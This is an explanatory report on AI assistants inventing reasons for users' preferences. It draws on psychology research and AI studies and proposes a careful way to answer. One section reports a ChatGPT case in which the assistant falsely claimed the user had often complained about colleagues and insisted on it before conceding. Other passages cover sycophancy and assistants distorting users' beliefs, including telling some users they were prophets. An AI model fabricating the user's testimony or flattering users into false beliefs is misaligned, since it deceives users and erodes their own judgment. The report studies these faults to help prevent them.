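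Agreement may also be the wrong thing to look for, since the childhood reply doesn't agree with anything the flat-hunter said. Yuan and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't fully explain why models settle ambiguous situations, because models sometimes replaced a user's worry with an equally confident alternative. For example, Claude told a student who thought a teacher had a low opinion of them that they were "probably reading too much into it". Such replacements were more common when the prompt described someone else's situation (6 of 36 replies) than when the user described their own (3 of 36). Those numbers are small, but they are consistent with a general tendency to give complete answers, whether or not they please the user.

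Nobody has shown that training on people's preferences makes models invent more explanations of users' tastes, though the hypothesis is reasonable and related evidence supports it. Researchers could test it by asking the same model, before and after such training, about preferences whose causes don't appear in the chat.

### A self-portrait with false citations

A ChatGPT user published an account of asking it how people come to like and dislike things. ChatGPT gave a general overview, then offered to apply it to the user. When the user accepted, ChatGPT promised to rely only on what they had explicitly told it. It listed several true details from earlier chats, including environmental law, Alaska and Switzerland, then described what the user valued in work and relationships, such as intellectual honesty and people whose words match their actions. The user found the description uncannily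 accurate.

When asked for examples, ChatGPT said the user had complained about colleagues who argued strategy brilliantly but shut down when emotions came up. The user replied that this was false and that they didn't discuss colleagues with ChatGPT at all. ChatGPT insisted that it had inferred nothing and that the user had described the problem many times. When the user pressed for one specific example, it finally conceded that they had never explicitly said these things.

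The user had switched on both of ChatGPT's memory features, which explains the true details. The claim about colleagues is harder to explain, but it may have been a guess based on what people in demanding jobs commonly complain about. If so, the true details would have made it more believable. The false citation was a separate and arguably worse error, because "you have said so many times" presents the guess as the user's own testimony, whereas a user can weigh "you may find some colleagues frustrating" as a guess.

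The case also shows that a user can receive an invented explanation without asking "why do I", since ChatGPT offered to turn a general question into a personal one.

ChatGPT's retraction doesn't prove that the citation was false. In Wu's experiments, many models abandoned their stated choice as soon as someone disagreed, so ChatGPT might have withdrawn a true claim under the same pressure. The stronger evidence is ChatGPT's failure to produce a single example and the user's own knowledge of what they had discussed. Only the full chat history could show for certain whether the citation was false. A single account like this shows that the error can happen, but not how often.

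### What researchers have counted instead

No published study seems to have directly measured how often assistants invent explanations of users' preferences. To do so, researchers would have to check each explanation against what the user had said. Several recent studies count something related, but none of their figures can substitute for that rate.

In Ayad and Mitra's study of moral questions, the share of replies with more than five "insight" words, such as "think" and "know", ranged from 18% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. Ayad and Mitra used this threshold to identify replies that often mentioned beliefs or feelings. The words could refer to the user, the other people in the conflict or the model itself, and the researchers didn't check whether the user's message supported them. Longer replies also had more chances to pass the threshold. A short reply that confidently invented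 one motive would not have counted.

Yan and colleagues report a higher figure, with assistants attributing a mental state to the user in 72% of replies, and in 78% when the user's last message had treated the assistant as having a mind. These attributions were about 17 percentage points more common in conversations about personal guidance than in ordinary use. The count includes harmless remarks such as "It sounds like you have a great plan already", and it would include the reply "You're worried about the rent" to a user who had just said "I'm worried about the rent". The users in the study were language models.

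Clinicians have complained more directly about unsupported claims. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 22 mental health professionals and trainees scripted chatbot conversations in which the client was withdrawing or objecting. The participants then rated replies written by versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They rated the replies 3 out of 5 for effectiveness on average and complained, among other things, that the chatbots assumed the client's emotions instead of asking about them. One expert said of some replies that "it just kind of assumes that this person's in a lot of pain". Another said that a chatbot trying to validate a client's feelings might get them wrong.

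Lee and colleagues don't report how many replies had this fault. The models also had to choose one of ten repair strategies and write a single reply, so they couldn't ask a question and then respond to the answer. The experts were more willing to leave a client's state uncertain. When one client gave very short answers, an expert said the client might be disengaging or might usually write that way.

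## What an explanation does to the person who receives it

The flat-hunter might answer the childhood reply with "Wow, that's so true." The assistant would then seem to have confirmation from the person best placed to give it, and might save the explanation in its user model. The user might also act on the explanation by viewing only houses like the one they grew up in, or start to distrust their taste for old buildings. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied why people agree with descriptions of themselves, but they know much less about what happens to a preference after someone else has explained it.

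### Thirty-nine copies of one sketch

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes a trick he played on his introductory psychology class. He had 39 students fill in a questionnaire about things like their hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, most of them taken from a newsstand astrology book.

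The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. They also marked each of its 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and on average marked about ten as true. All but one agreed with "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", while only 12 agreed with "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic".

People tend to accept vague descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, even when the descriptions would fit almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to offer a little something for everybody.

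Most of Forer's students were right about themselves, since someone who is self-critical should agree with a statement that they are. Their mistake was to credit the questionnaire with insight, and 38 of them rated it 4 or 5. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. Across the class, Forer found no significant relation between the number of statements a student accepted and their rating of the questionnaire. Similarly, a user who recognises themselves in one of an assistant's remarks may come to trust its next one.

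Forer then told the class what he had done. Three weeks later he asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings of the sketch. Sixteen had given it a 5, and half of those remembered a lower number. People who find out that an explanation was made up may therefore underestimate how convincing they found it.

### What makes a description convincing

A single class without a comparison group can't show which features of the sketch persuaded people. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews later experiments that varied these features. People usually rated a general description as more accurate when told it had been written for them than when told it was true of people in general. They also accepted favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. An assistant's answer automatically has the advantage of seeming written for the user, because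 it arrives in a private chat and mentions the user's own flats.

People's judgments also depended on what experimenters asked. In a 1984 study by Harris and Greene, people rated Barnum descriptions as more accurate than real personality test results, but also as less individual. So people can notice that a description would fit others just as well, at least when someone asks about that. Asking only whether the description is true doesn't prompt them to check how widely it applies.

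Dickson and Kelly reject the idea that people accept these statements because they are gullible. The statements do fit, and people have nothing to compare them with. People are often good at rejecting specific false statements. For example, hardly anyone would agree that they have one brown eye and one grey.

The childhood reply mixes both kinds of statement. "Part of you is still looking for a place where someone took care of you" could appear in Forer's sketch. The claim that this longing explains the marks for eight flats is much more specific, but the user can't easily check it the way they could check the colour of their eyes. If they recognise the longing, they may accept the explanation too.

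Dickson and Kelly also point out that clients may praise vague interpretations more than specific and accurate ones, and so teach clinicians to be vague. Assistants trained on users' approval could learn to be vague in the same way.

### Flattering and unflattering forecasts

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, tested the effect on 238 people. They first answered questions about astrology and personality and played an investment game, in which they spread $10,000 of pretend money over three levels of risk for ten rounds. Each person then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology and their personality but actually fixed in advance. A random half read flattering predictions, for example that they would invest rationally and earn higher returns. The others read that they would be impulsive and earn less.

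People rated the predictions from 1 to 7, so 4 is the midpoint. These are the averages across all three supposed sources:

| Quality rated | Flattering predictions | Unflattering predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalised | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |

Lee expresses the gaps as increases of 22% to 42%, based on a statistical model of the ratings, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1 and has no real zero. The averages are more informative. People leaned towards accepting the flattering predictions and rejecting the unflattering ones, and neither group was enthusiastic. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, a paper on the same experiment by Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), concludes that people generally found the predictions convincing, which is fair for the flattering half.

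People rated the supposed AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones and about as valid as those based on personality. Those who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. The study's design may explain part of that link, because each person's three predictions were either all flattering or all unflattering. The researchers found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were harder to convince.

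Lee's experiment doesn't show whether people believed the flattering predictions more because they liked praise or because those predictions were true of more people. Someone who has just played ten careful rounds has some reason to think "rational investor" fits better than "impulsive". Dickson and Kelly report the same objection to the older studies, where making a statement more favourable also changed how many people it described. Lee's experiment also included no genuine predictions, so we don't know how much more people would have believed those.

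### How much "that's so true" is worth

An assistant that treats a user's agreement as confirmation has to ask how often users would agree if the explanation were wrong. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreeing if right ÷ chance of agreeing if wrong)

Suppose there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a childhood home explains the flat-hunter's preference, and that users agree with 90% of correct explanations of this kind and 60% of incorrect ones. If the flat-hunter replies "that's so true", the odds are multiplied by 1.5, and the probability rises from 10% to about 14%. If users agreed with only 10% of incorrect explanations, the same reply would raise it to 50%.

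These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often users accept wrong explanations of their preferences. The Barnum studies give some reason to expect a high rate when an explanation is vague, pleasant and addressed to the user personally. But Forer's students mostly agreed with true statements and Lee's participants judged predictions, so the studies don't establish that the rate is high.

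When a user accepts most descriptions of themselves, their disagreement is stronger evidence than their agreement. On the same assumptions, users reject 10% of correct explanations and 40% of incorrect ones, so "No, I hated that house" lowers the probability that the explanation is correct from 10% to under 3%.

A user's agreement loses almost all its value as evidence if they keep asking until an answer feels right. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 people in China who regularly use AI for fortune-telling and examined 1,842 posts in online communities. Users often repeated a query with small changes until the answer matched what they expected. A flat-hunter who generates five replies and then accepts one would have accepted something in any case. They may have rejected the other four because they knew their own preferences, but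 the assistant can't tell that from their decision to stop.

Other people's enthusiasm is also poor evidence that an explanation is accurate. Some users call DeepSeek's fortune-telling "scarily" accurate, which *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes partly to the Barnum effect and partly to selective reporting, since people are more likely to post about a surprisingly accurate reading than an inaccurate one.

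### Jam, courses and posters

Even people who invent their own reasons for a preference can change it by doing so. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and expert opinion came from other students who had evaluated the courses. Participants who analysed their reasons, and those who evaluated every attribute of every course, made choices that matched expert opinion less well than a control group's choices did.

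In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raise the objection that disagreeing with experts about jam does a person no harm if they enjoy what they eat. They designed another experiment to address it, asking people how happy they were with what they had chosen.

They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they picked while the experimenter was out of the room.

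Of the 21 women in the control group, 20 took a painting. Of the 22 who had analysed their reasons, 14 took a painting and eight took a humorous poster. About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied than the control group by about half a standard deviation.

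Wilson and colleagues think that people wrote down what was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat poster than what is good about a Monet. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings then followed their reasons very closely. Later, on this account, the reasons faded and their old taste came back, but those who had chosen a humorous poster still had it.

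The data fit only part of this account. Among the women who took a painting, those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied than the controls, although this account would not predict that they regret their choice. But comparing these smaller groups is risky because the women chose which poster to take, and because only six of the eight who took a humorous poster answered the phone.

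The supporting evidence also comes largely from Wilson's own group. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, studied the course choices again with a modified procedure to examine how the effect arises. The 1993 experiment, with its 40 phone interviews, remains thin support for the drop in satisfaction.

Wilson and colleagues say that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way. The effect of explaining was stronger in women who had taken few art courses. It should disappear when the reasons that come to mind agree with the feeling, even if those reasons are wrong. For example, someone who loves a painting and wrongly credits its colours should go on loving it.

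That last condition matters for the flat-hunter. "You like old buildings because you have an eye for craftsmanship" might be entirely made up and still not change the preference. The childhood reply is riskier because it presents the preference as a symptom, which the user may decide they should get over.

The well-supported reply about light carries a risk too. Light is easy to name and already has a column in the table. A user who hears that their marks follow the light may focus on it at the next flat and overlook whatever they couldn't put into words, perhaps the proportions of the rooms. The reply would be accurate about the eight flats but could still lead to a worse decision about the ninth. Nobody has tested this, since the students and the poster-choosers all produced their own reasons. An assistant's explanation might have less effect, because the user didn't think of it, or more,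 because it sounds authoritative.

### When people come to prefer what they never chose

In the card-trick experiments, people often explained a choice they hadn't made. Two follow-ups asked whether the false choice affected what they preferred later.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the trick with pairs of faces and then had people choose between the same pairs again. After a swap, people more often chose the face they had originally rejected. They also found that face more attractive when they later rated each face on its own.

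*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 140 people stated their views on political issues and the researchers secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. People corrected about half the changes. When they rated the same issues again, their views had moved towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger in the group that had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

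The comparison between these groups comes closer than any other to isolating the effect of giving an explanation. Both groups saw the same kind of false answer, supplied by the experimenters, so the larger shift must come from participants having to argue for it with their own reasons.

An assistant that mixed up viewings 2 and 3 could create this situation by accident, and the flat-hunter might really come to prefer the flat they had marked lower. That would do little harm, since the two flats are so similar. A false summary of how someone feels about a job or a partner could do more damage, though people would presumably be more likely to notice it.

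The childhood reply reverses the roles, because the user's preference is real and the assistant supplies the explanation. Researchers could study this by having people rate some flats, then giving each person an invented explanation of their preferences, one based on their ratings, or none. Participants would then choose among new flats immediately and again a month later. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that invented explanations change users' preferences is an inference from experiments that each contain only part of the situation.

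### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of assistants' effects on users' beliefs, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for three kinds of harm: the assistant leading the user to false beliefs, the user handing over their value judgments, and the user handing over decisions that depend on their values.

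Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe case, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over value judgments were rarer, but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates were much higher for personal subjects. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1% for software development.

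"Potential" means the conversation could have had this effect. In 0.048% of all conversations, the researchers found signs that it had, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found no such signs for value judgments. They regard these rates as lower bounds, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never come back to say so.

The model's grades are rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but the model could still choose "mild" where a person would have chosen "moderate", and the 8% figure depends on that boundary.

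False beliefs most often arose when the assistant validated what a user already thought. The next most common cause was false precision, where the assistant gave specific details about something nobody could know. The childhood reply resembles this second cause. The beliefs were most often about other people's minds, but a substantial share were about the user's own identity, abilities or self-image. In some of these cases, the assistant assured users that they were prophets.

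Sharma and colleagues didn't isolate explanations of users' own preferences, so the 0.076% and the 8% don't measure how often an assistant misleads someone about why they like or want something. The method might also miss such cases, because a pleasant exchange about old houses and childhood that ends in the user's thanks contains little that would lead a model to flag it.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs up, as were those where the transcript showed that a user had taken on a false belief. The share of thumbs up was well below average where the user had acted or judged against their own values, and the signs of that often included regret. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong,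 but a false belief feels like any other belief. So a thumbs up, like a reply of "that's so true", doesn't show that an explanation is true.

The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to select among Claude's replies to 360 prompts. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of potentially harmful replies. This fits the weak effect Cheng and colleagues found for sycophancy, and suggests that training with such a reward model may not remove the problem even if it doesn't cause it.

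### The case for useful confabulation

So far an unfounded explanation has looked like a pure cost. Some philosophers disagree. Bortolotti, whose stocking shoppers appeared earlier, argues in the same paper that confabulating can be better than giving no explanation. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, argue that describing one's own mind is partly a way of shaping it. Together their arguments support this case:

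1. People often can't find out what caused a preference, so they can only give an unfounded explanation or none.
2. Giving an explanation helps them see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents.
3. Saying "I care about light" is also a commitment. The speaker will tend to look for light from then on, and other people will expect them to.
4. A description that had no basis when the person gave it can therefore become true of them.

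If all this is right, correcting Roberto, who picked his stockings because of their position but says he chose them for their brightness, could do him some harm and little good. Bortolotti accepts that unfounded explanations also have drawbacks, because one often leads to other unfounded beliefs.

The political experiment gives the third and fourth premises some support, since people who argued for a view moved towards it and the change lasted a week. The poster study counts against those premises, because the women in it also committed themselves to reasons in writing and, if Wilson and colleagues are right, their earlier taste returned within weeks. The two studies differ too much in measures and subjects to say when a self-description lasts, even though their follow-up periods, one week and three and a half weeks, are fairly close.

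Bortolotti's defence of unfounded explanations covers only people who have no better one available. Roberto qualifies because he can't see that position influenced him. The flat-hunter's assistant can see the marks, so the defence doesn't cover it when it gives an unfounded explanation instead of offering the pattern of light or saying that the notes don't show a cause.

Whether an explanation helps a person's sense of competence depends on what it contains. People who confabulate usually cite something that speaks for their choice, such as brightness or quality, and so present themselves as someone who chooses for reasons. The childhood reply implies that the user was moved by a need they hadn't noticed but the assistant had. That seems more likely to weaken their confidence in their own judgment. An invented compliment about craftsmanship would be less likely to have that effect.

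It is harder for an assistant's explanation to commit the user to anything. A flat-hunter who says "I care about light" takes responsibility for living up to it, but they have promised nothing when an assistant says it about them. They can still adopt the description, as people adopt what friends, parents and therapists say about them, so its outside origin doesn't rule out commitment. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people's own explanations mostly come from shared theories anyway.

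But if the user adopts the explanation, its power to shape them is a reason for caution. The people in the political experiment became more consistent with a view that the researchers had picked for them, often the reverse of their own. They did become more coherent, but it is hard to see how that benefited them. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. Even if that position is too strong, becoming true later can't justify an explanation that the user accepted because they thought it was already true.

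The defence works better when the assistant offers a commitment to try instead of an explanation. It could tell the flat-hunter, "You could decide to make light your priority, and see whether you like the flats you find." This doesn't claim to know what caused their earlier marks, so it needs no evidence about the cause, and the flat-hunter can take it up knowing that it is a choice.

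## How to answer without inventing a reason

An assistant can give the flat-hunter a useful answer without knowing what caused the preference. One way to do it has five steps:

1. Settle which "why" the user means.
2. Report the pattern in what they have said, and cite the notes that show it.
3. Offer two or three rival explanations, with the evidence for each.
4. Say what is unknown.
5. Ask one question whose answer would separate the explanations, or propose a small test.

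No study has tested these steps together, but each is meant to prevent a fault described earlier. For example, an assistant that had to cite its notes would have been unlikely to tell a user that they often complained about their colleagues, because it would have had no message to cite.

### The five steps and the eight flats

"Why do I keep preferring the old buildings?" is most naturally read as a request for a pattern, so the assistant can start with that instead of making the user choose between four meanings of "why". If the user wanted to know whether they were being unreasonable, they can say so after losing only a few seconds. Asking first makes more sense when a wrong guess could hurt the user, as with "Why do I still love him?", which may be a request for comfort.

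The marks match how bright the flats are. The assistant should say which flats it counted as bright (1, 4, 6 and 7) so that the user can correct a mistake, for instance if flat 6 looked bright only because every lamp was on.

The notes support three explanations to different degrees:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that it isn't the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Every bright flat has a higher mark than every dark one | Number 6 is bright but scored below the bright old flats |
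| High ceilings | The three flats with high ceilings have the three highest marks | Number 6 has ordinary ceilings but beat every dark flat |
| Age of the building | Old flats beat new ones by 1.3 points among the bright flats and 0.7 among the dark | The dark old flat scored below the bright new one |

All three could be partly true. The childhood home isn't in the table because the notes contain nothing for or against it. The assistant could still ask whether the user has lived in an old building before, since it would be asking for a fact, not supplying a cause.

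In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) proposes building user models this way, with several competing hypotheses about what is in the user's mind, each with its own confidence level. In Gena's example, an elderly person hesitates and doesn't mention their medication to a care robot. They may believe they have taken it, have forgotten it, or be avoiding the subject. The robot keeps all three possibilities open and tentatively asks whether they have taken it yet. The proposal has no data behind it so far, and a polite question like this one can fail to separate the hypotheses. Looking in the pill box would help more, because someone who believes they took the medication would say yes, but so might someone who wants to change the subject.

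The assistant should be specific about what it doesn't know. "I don't know what time of day you saw each flat" is more useful than "I could be wrong", because the user may remember and can tell the assistant.

The reply should end with a question whose answer depends on which explanation is right. The reply about light near the start of this report ended with the question of whether the user would have wanted number 6 more if the building had been old. That question is weak because someone who imagines an old building may also imagine high ceilings. A better version is "If number 6 had high ceilings and nothing else changed, would it still be a 7?"

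The wording of the question matters too. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), four mental health professionals reviewed conversations between 19 young adults and a GPT-4-based chatbot designed to help people question unhelpful thoughts. One reviewer advised against questions that end in "right?", because anxious people tend to agree to please. The same reviewer noticed that the chatbot took "maybe" as a yes, although people who say it are often closer to no. Another reviewer objected when a user said they were embarrassed and the chatbot replaced that feeling with a different one by calling the experience "tough".

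These are the opinions of a few professionals about an old model, and the study didn't test whether different wording would have changed anyone's answers. But following the advice has no downside. A question like "So it's the light, right?" encourages the user to say yes whether or not it's true. If the flat-hunter replies "maybe, I guess", the assistant shouldn't save "User prefers bright flats because light matters most to them". It could save "Marks followed light across eight viewings; user unsure", which will still be accurate if the subject comes up again in six months.

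### Six pairs of flats

Suppose the flat-hunter answers, "Maybe it's the light, but the old ones were quieter too." The table doesn't include noise, so the assistant can't tell from it whether light or quiet explains the preference, but it can propose a test.

It makes up six pairs of flats, each with a bright flat on a busy street and a dim but quiet one. The flats in a pair have the same rent, commute, ceiling height and age. The amount of light and noise varies from pair to pair so that the user isn't answering the same question six times. The bright flat comes first in three of the pairs, in case order affects the choice, as position seems to have done with the stockings.

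Before the user chooses, the assistant should write down what each explanation predicts. For example, it might predict that a person who cares more about daylight picks the brighter flat with probability 0.7, and that one who cares more about quiet picks it with probability 0.3. These probabilities are not 1 and 0 because even someone who cares more about daylight will sometimes find a street too noisy.

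The user picks the brighter flat five times out of six. The chance of that result is:

daylight-lover: 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.303

quiet-lover: 6 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7 ≈ 0.010

The 6 is there because any of the six pairs could have been the exception. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the user is a daylight-lover:

likelihood ratio = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30

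Each bright choice multiplies the odds that the user is a daylight-lover by 7/3, and each quiet choice divides them by 7/3, so five bright choices and one quiet choice multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

| Brighter flat chosen | Odds of daylight over quiet | Probability of daylight |
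|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 of 6 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 5 of 6 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 6 of 6 | 161 to 1 | 99% |

The 97% depends heavily on the assumptions. With 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.7 and 0.3, the same five choices give only 84%. The calculation also assumes that the user is one of two kinds of person. Someone who cares about neither light nor quiet, and picks either flat with equal probability, would choose the brighter one exactly five times with probability 6/64, or about 0.09. If all three kinds were equally likely before the test, the probability afterwards would be 74% that the user is a daylight-lover and 23% that they choose at random.

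More pairs would rule out random choice but wouldn't separate daylight from a third factor that always accompanies it. An assistant making up attractive bright flats might put them all on the top floor. A person who wanted a view would then make the same choices as a person who wanted daylight, and the assistant couldn't distinguish them even after six hundred pairs. If daylight, quiet and a view had started out equally likely, daylight and a view would each end at 49%. Changing the pairs would help, for example by setting a bright ground-floor flat against a dim one with a view.

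Two other problems are harder to fix. The user has already heard that their marks follow the light, so they may pick bright flats to be consistent. The assistant could run the test before reporting the pattern, but it would then be withholding the answer to a direct question. I think most flat-hunters would rather have the answer and accept a slightly biased test. The second problem is that a busy street is easier to tolerate on a screen than at three in the morning, so visiting number 7 again after dark might teach the user more than all six pairs.

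Even a perfect test would show only that daylight counts for more than quiet when the differences are about this large, since an attribute's influence depends on both its weight and how much the options differ. It wouldn't show why daylight matters to this person. They may work at a desk by the window, feel low in winter, or have grown up in a bright house. All of these explanations predict the same five choices, so the test doesn't change how likely they are relative to each other. The user may be able to give a reason, such as "I paint at weekends", and the assistant can accept that as their reason. They may never learn what first made them care about light, but they don't need to know that to choose a flat.

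### How clinicians offer an interpretation

Therapists also suggest causes that a client hasn't mentioned. In *Move by Move* (August 2026), Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues worked with licensed psychologists to sort what therapists do into ten types of "move", and wrote a manual for recognising them. All the authors are affiliated with the company Sword Health.

An interpretation, in the manual, is a therapist's own hypothesis about the meaning, function, cause or pattern of what the client has described. It differs from reflecting back what the client said, which adds no new explanation. The manual's advice on interpreting comes down to a few rules:

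- Wait until there is enough context to support a plausible hypothesis.
- Tie the interpretation to things the person has actually shared, and say what it connects.
- Put it tentatively, as one possible way of understanding the matter.
- Invite the person to correct it or say that it doesn't fit.
- Avoid diagnoses, and explanations more complex than the material supports.

The manual counts an interpretation as an interpretation even when the therapist phrases it as a question, so "Could it be that old buildings remind you of your childhood home?" would still need support from the chat. The manual advises tentativeness, and most of its sample interpretations begin with words like "I wonder if", but one reads, "Part of you wants closeness, while another part expects hurt". That is as unhedged as the childhood reply, although a therapist might have many sessions to support it.

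The same rules apply when there are no options to compare. Suppose a user has agreed to visit an aunt and asks why they are dreading it. Earlier in the chat they mentioned a quarrel about money on the last visit, and a four-hour drive. An assistant could say, "You mentioned the quarrel about money and the drive. I wonder if the quarrel is the bigger part, though I may be wrong. Would you still dread seeing her if she were coming to you?" A visit from the aunt would remove the drive but not the quarrel. If the dread disappears, the drive becomes a more likely reason, as does something about the aunt's house that nobody has mentioned.

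Baldo and colleagues then compared how often clinicians and models made each move. The clinicians' data came from 19 transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy and closely related approaches, with 868 therapist turns in total. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra read each session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In another, the same models led whole sessions while another model played 40 invented clients. A language model classified all the turns.

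| Share of turns containing the move | Clinicians | Models continuing clinicians' sessions | Models leading simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflecting or validating what the client said | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Interpreting | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Explaining how something works in general | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

Given the same conversation as the clinicians, the models asked questions more than twice as often and interpreted about half as often. When the models led the sessions, they interpreted about four times as often as the clinicians. So models don't always interpret too much. They seem to interpret more when they have no human therapist's turns to imitate, but the clients were different too, and Baldo and colleagues consider the cause unsettled.

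The models' instructions may explain part of both results. They limited the models to doing one thing per turn, in at most two sentences, and added that a single question was enough, which favours questions over reflections. They also told the models to explore underlying emotions and connect what the client said to patterns, which is close to asking for interpretations. The clinicians were speaking aloud and could see their clients, and some of their recordings may have been training demonstrations.

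Interpretations were also fairly hard to recognise. Five psychologists labelled the transcripts independently, and their agreement was 0.45 on interpretations and 0.71 on questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The classifier agreed with the psychologists at least as well as they agreed with each other.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to make the models behave more like clinicians. They turned each type of move into a tool that the model had to call before it replied, so that it had to decide what kind of reply to give. On average, the gap between the models' and the clinicians' shares fell from 7.8 percentage points to 4.2. Describing the same moves in the instructions reduced it only to 7.3 points. But in the sessions that models led, interpretations stayed at 14.3% even with the tools.

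The study describes what clinicians do and doesn't claim that their rates are right. It also counts interpretations without checking whether each one was tentative or had any support in the conversation. A therapist who interprets in 3% of turns could be inventing every interpretation, while a model that interprets in 14% could be citing the client's own words each time. The clinicians who complained that chatbots assume a client's emotions were objecting to unsupported interpretations, which these counts don't separate from supported ones.

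### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Several parts of OpenAI's updated Model Spec bear on the flat-hunter's question. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. In a passage from the new text, quoted in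 Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the person's judgment with its own. The example is a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

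These passages are mostly about what users want the model to do. Applying them to explanations of why a user wants something takes a further step:

| What OpenAI's guidance states | What follows for the flat-hunter, by inference |
|---|---|
| Be truthful about uncertainty | Don't name a cause that the notes don't show |
| Don't privately decide what someone really wants | Don't tell the user that what they really want is to feel safe |
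| Use context and memories, but don't overgeneralise from them | Don't explain eight marks by one saved note about a grandmother's cottage |
| Strengthen people's ability to understand and choose | Show the averages, offer rival explanations and let the user test them |

The inference in the first row is nearly automatic. The inference in the last row is much weaker, because a model could help someone understand their choices using only the averages, without mentioning a test.

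OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written in March about the spec's previous version, separates hard rules, which no user can change, from defaults, which users can. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. Mowshowitz reports that this hierarchy is essentially unchanged. So if the flat-hunter writes "Give me a Freudian reading of my flat-hunting, just for fun", the assistant can presumably offer the childhood home as an explanation, but it shouldn't save that explanation as a fact about the user.

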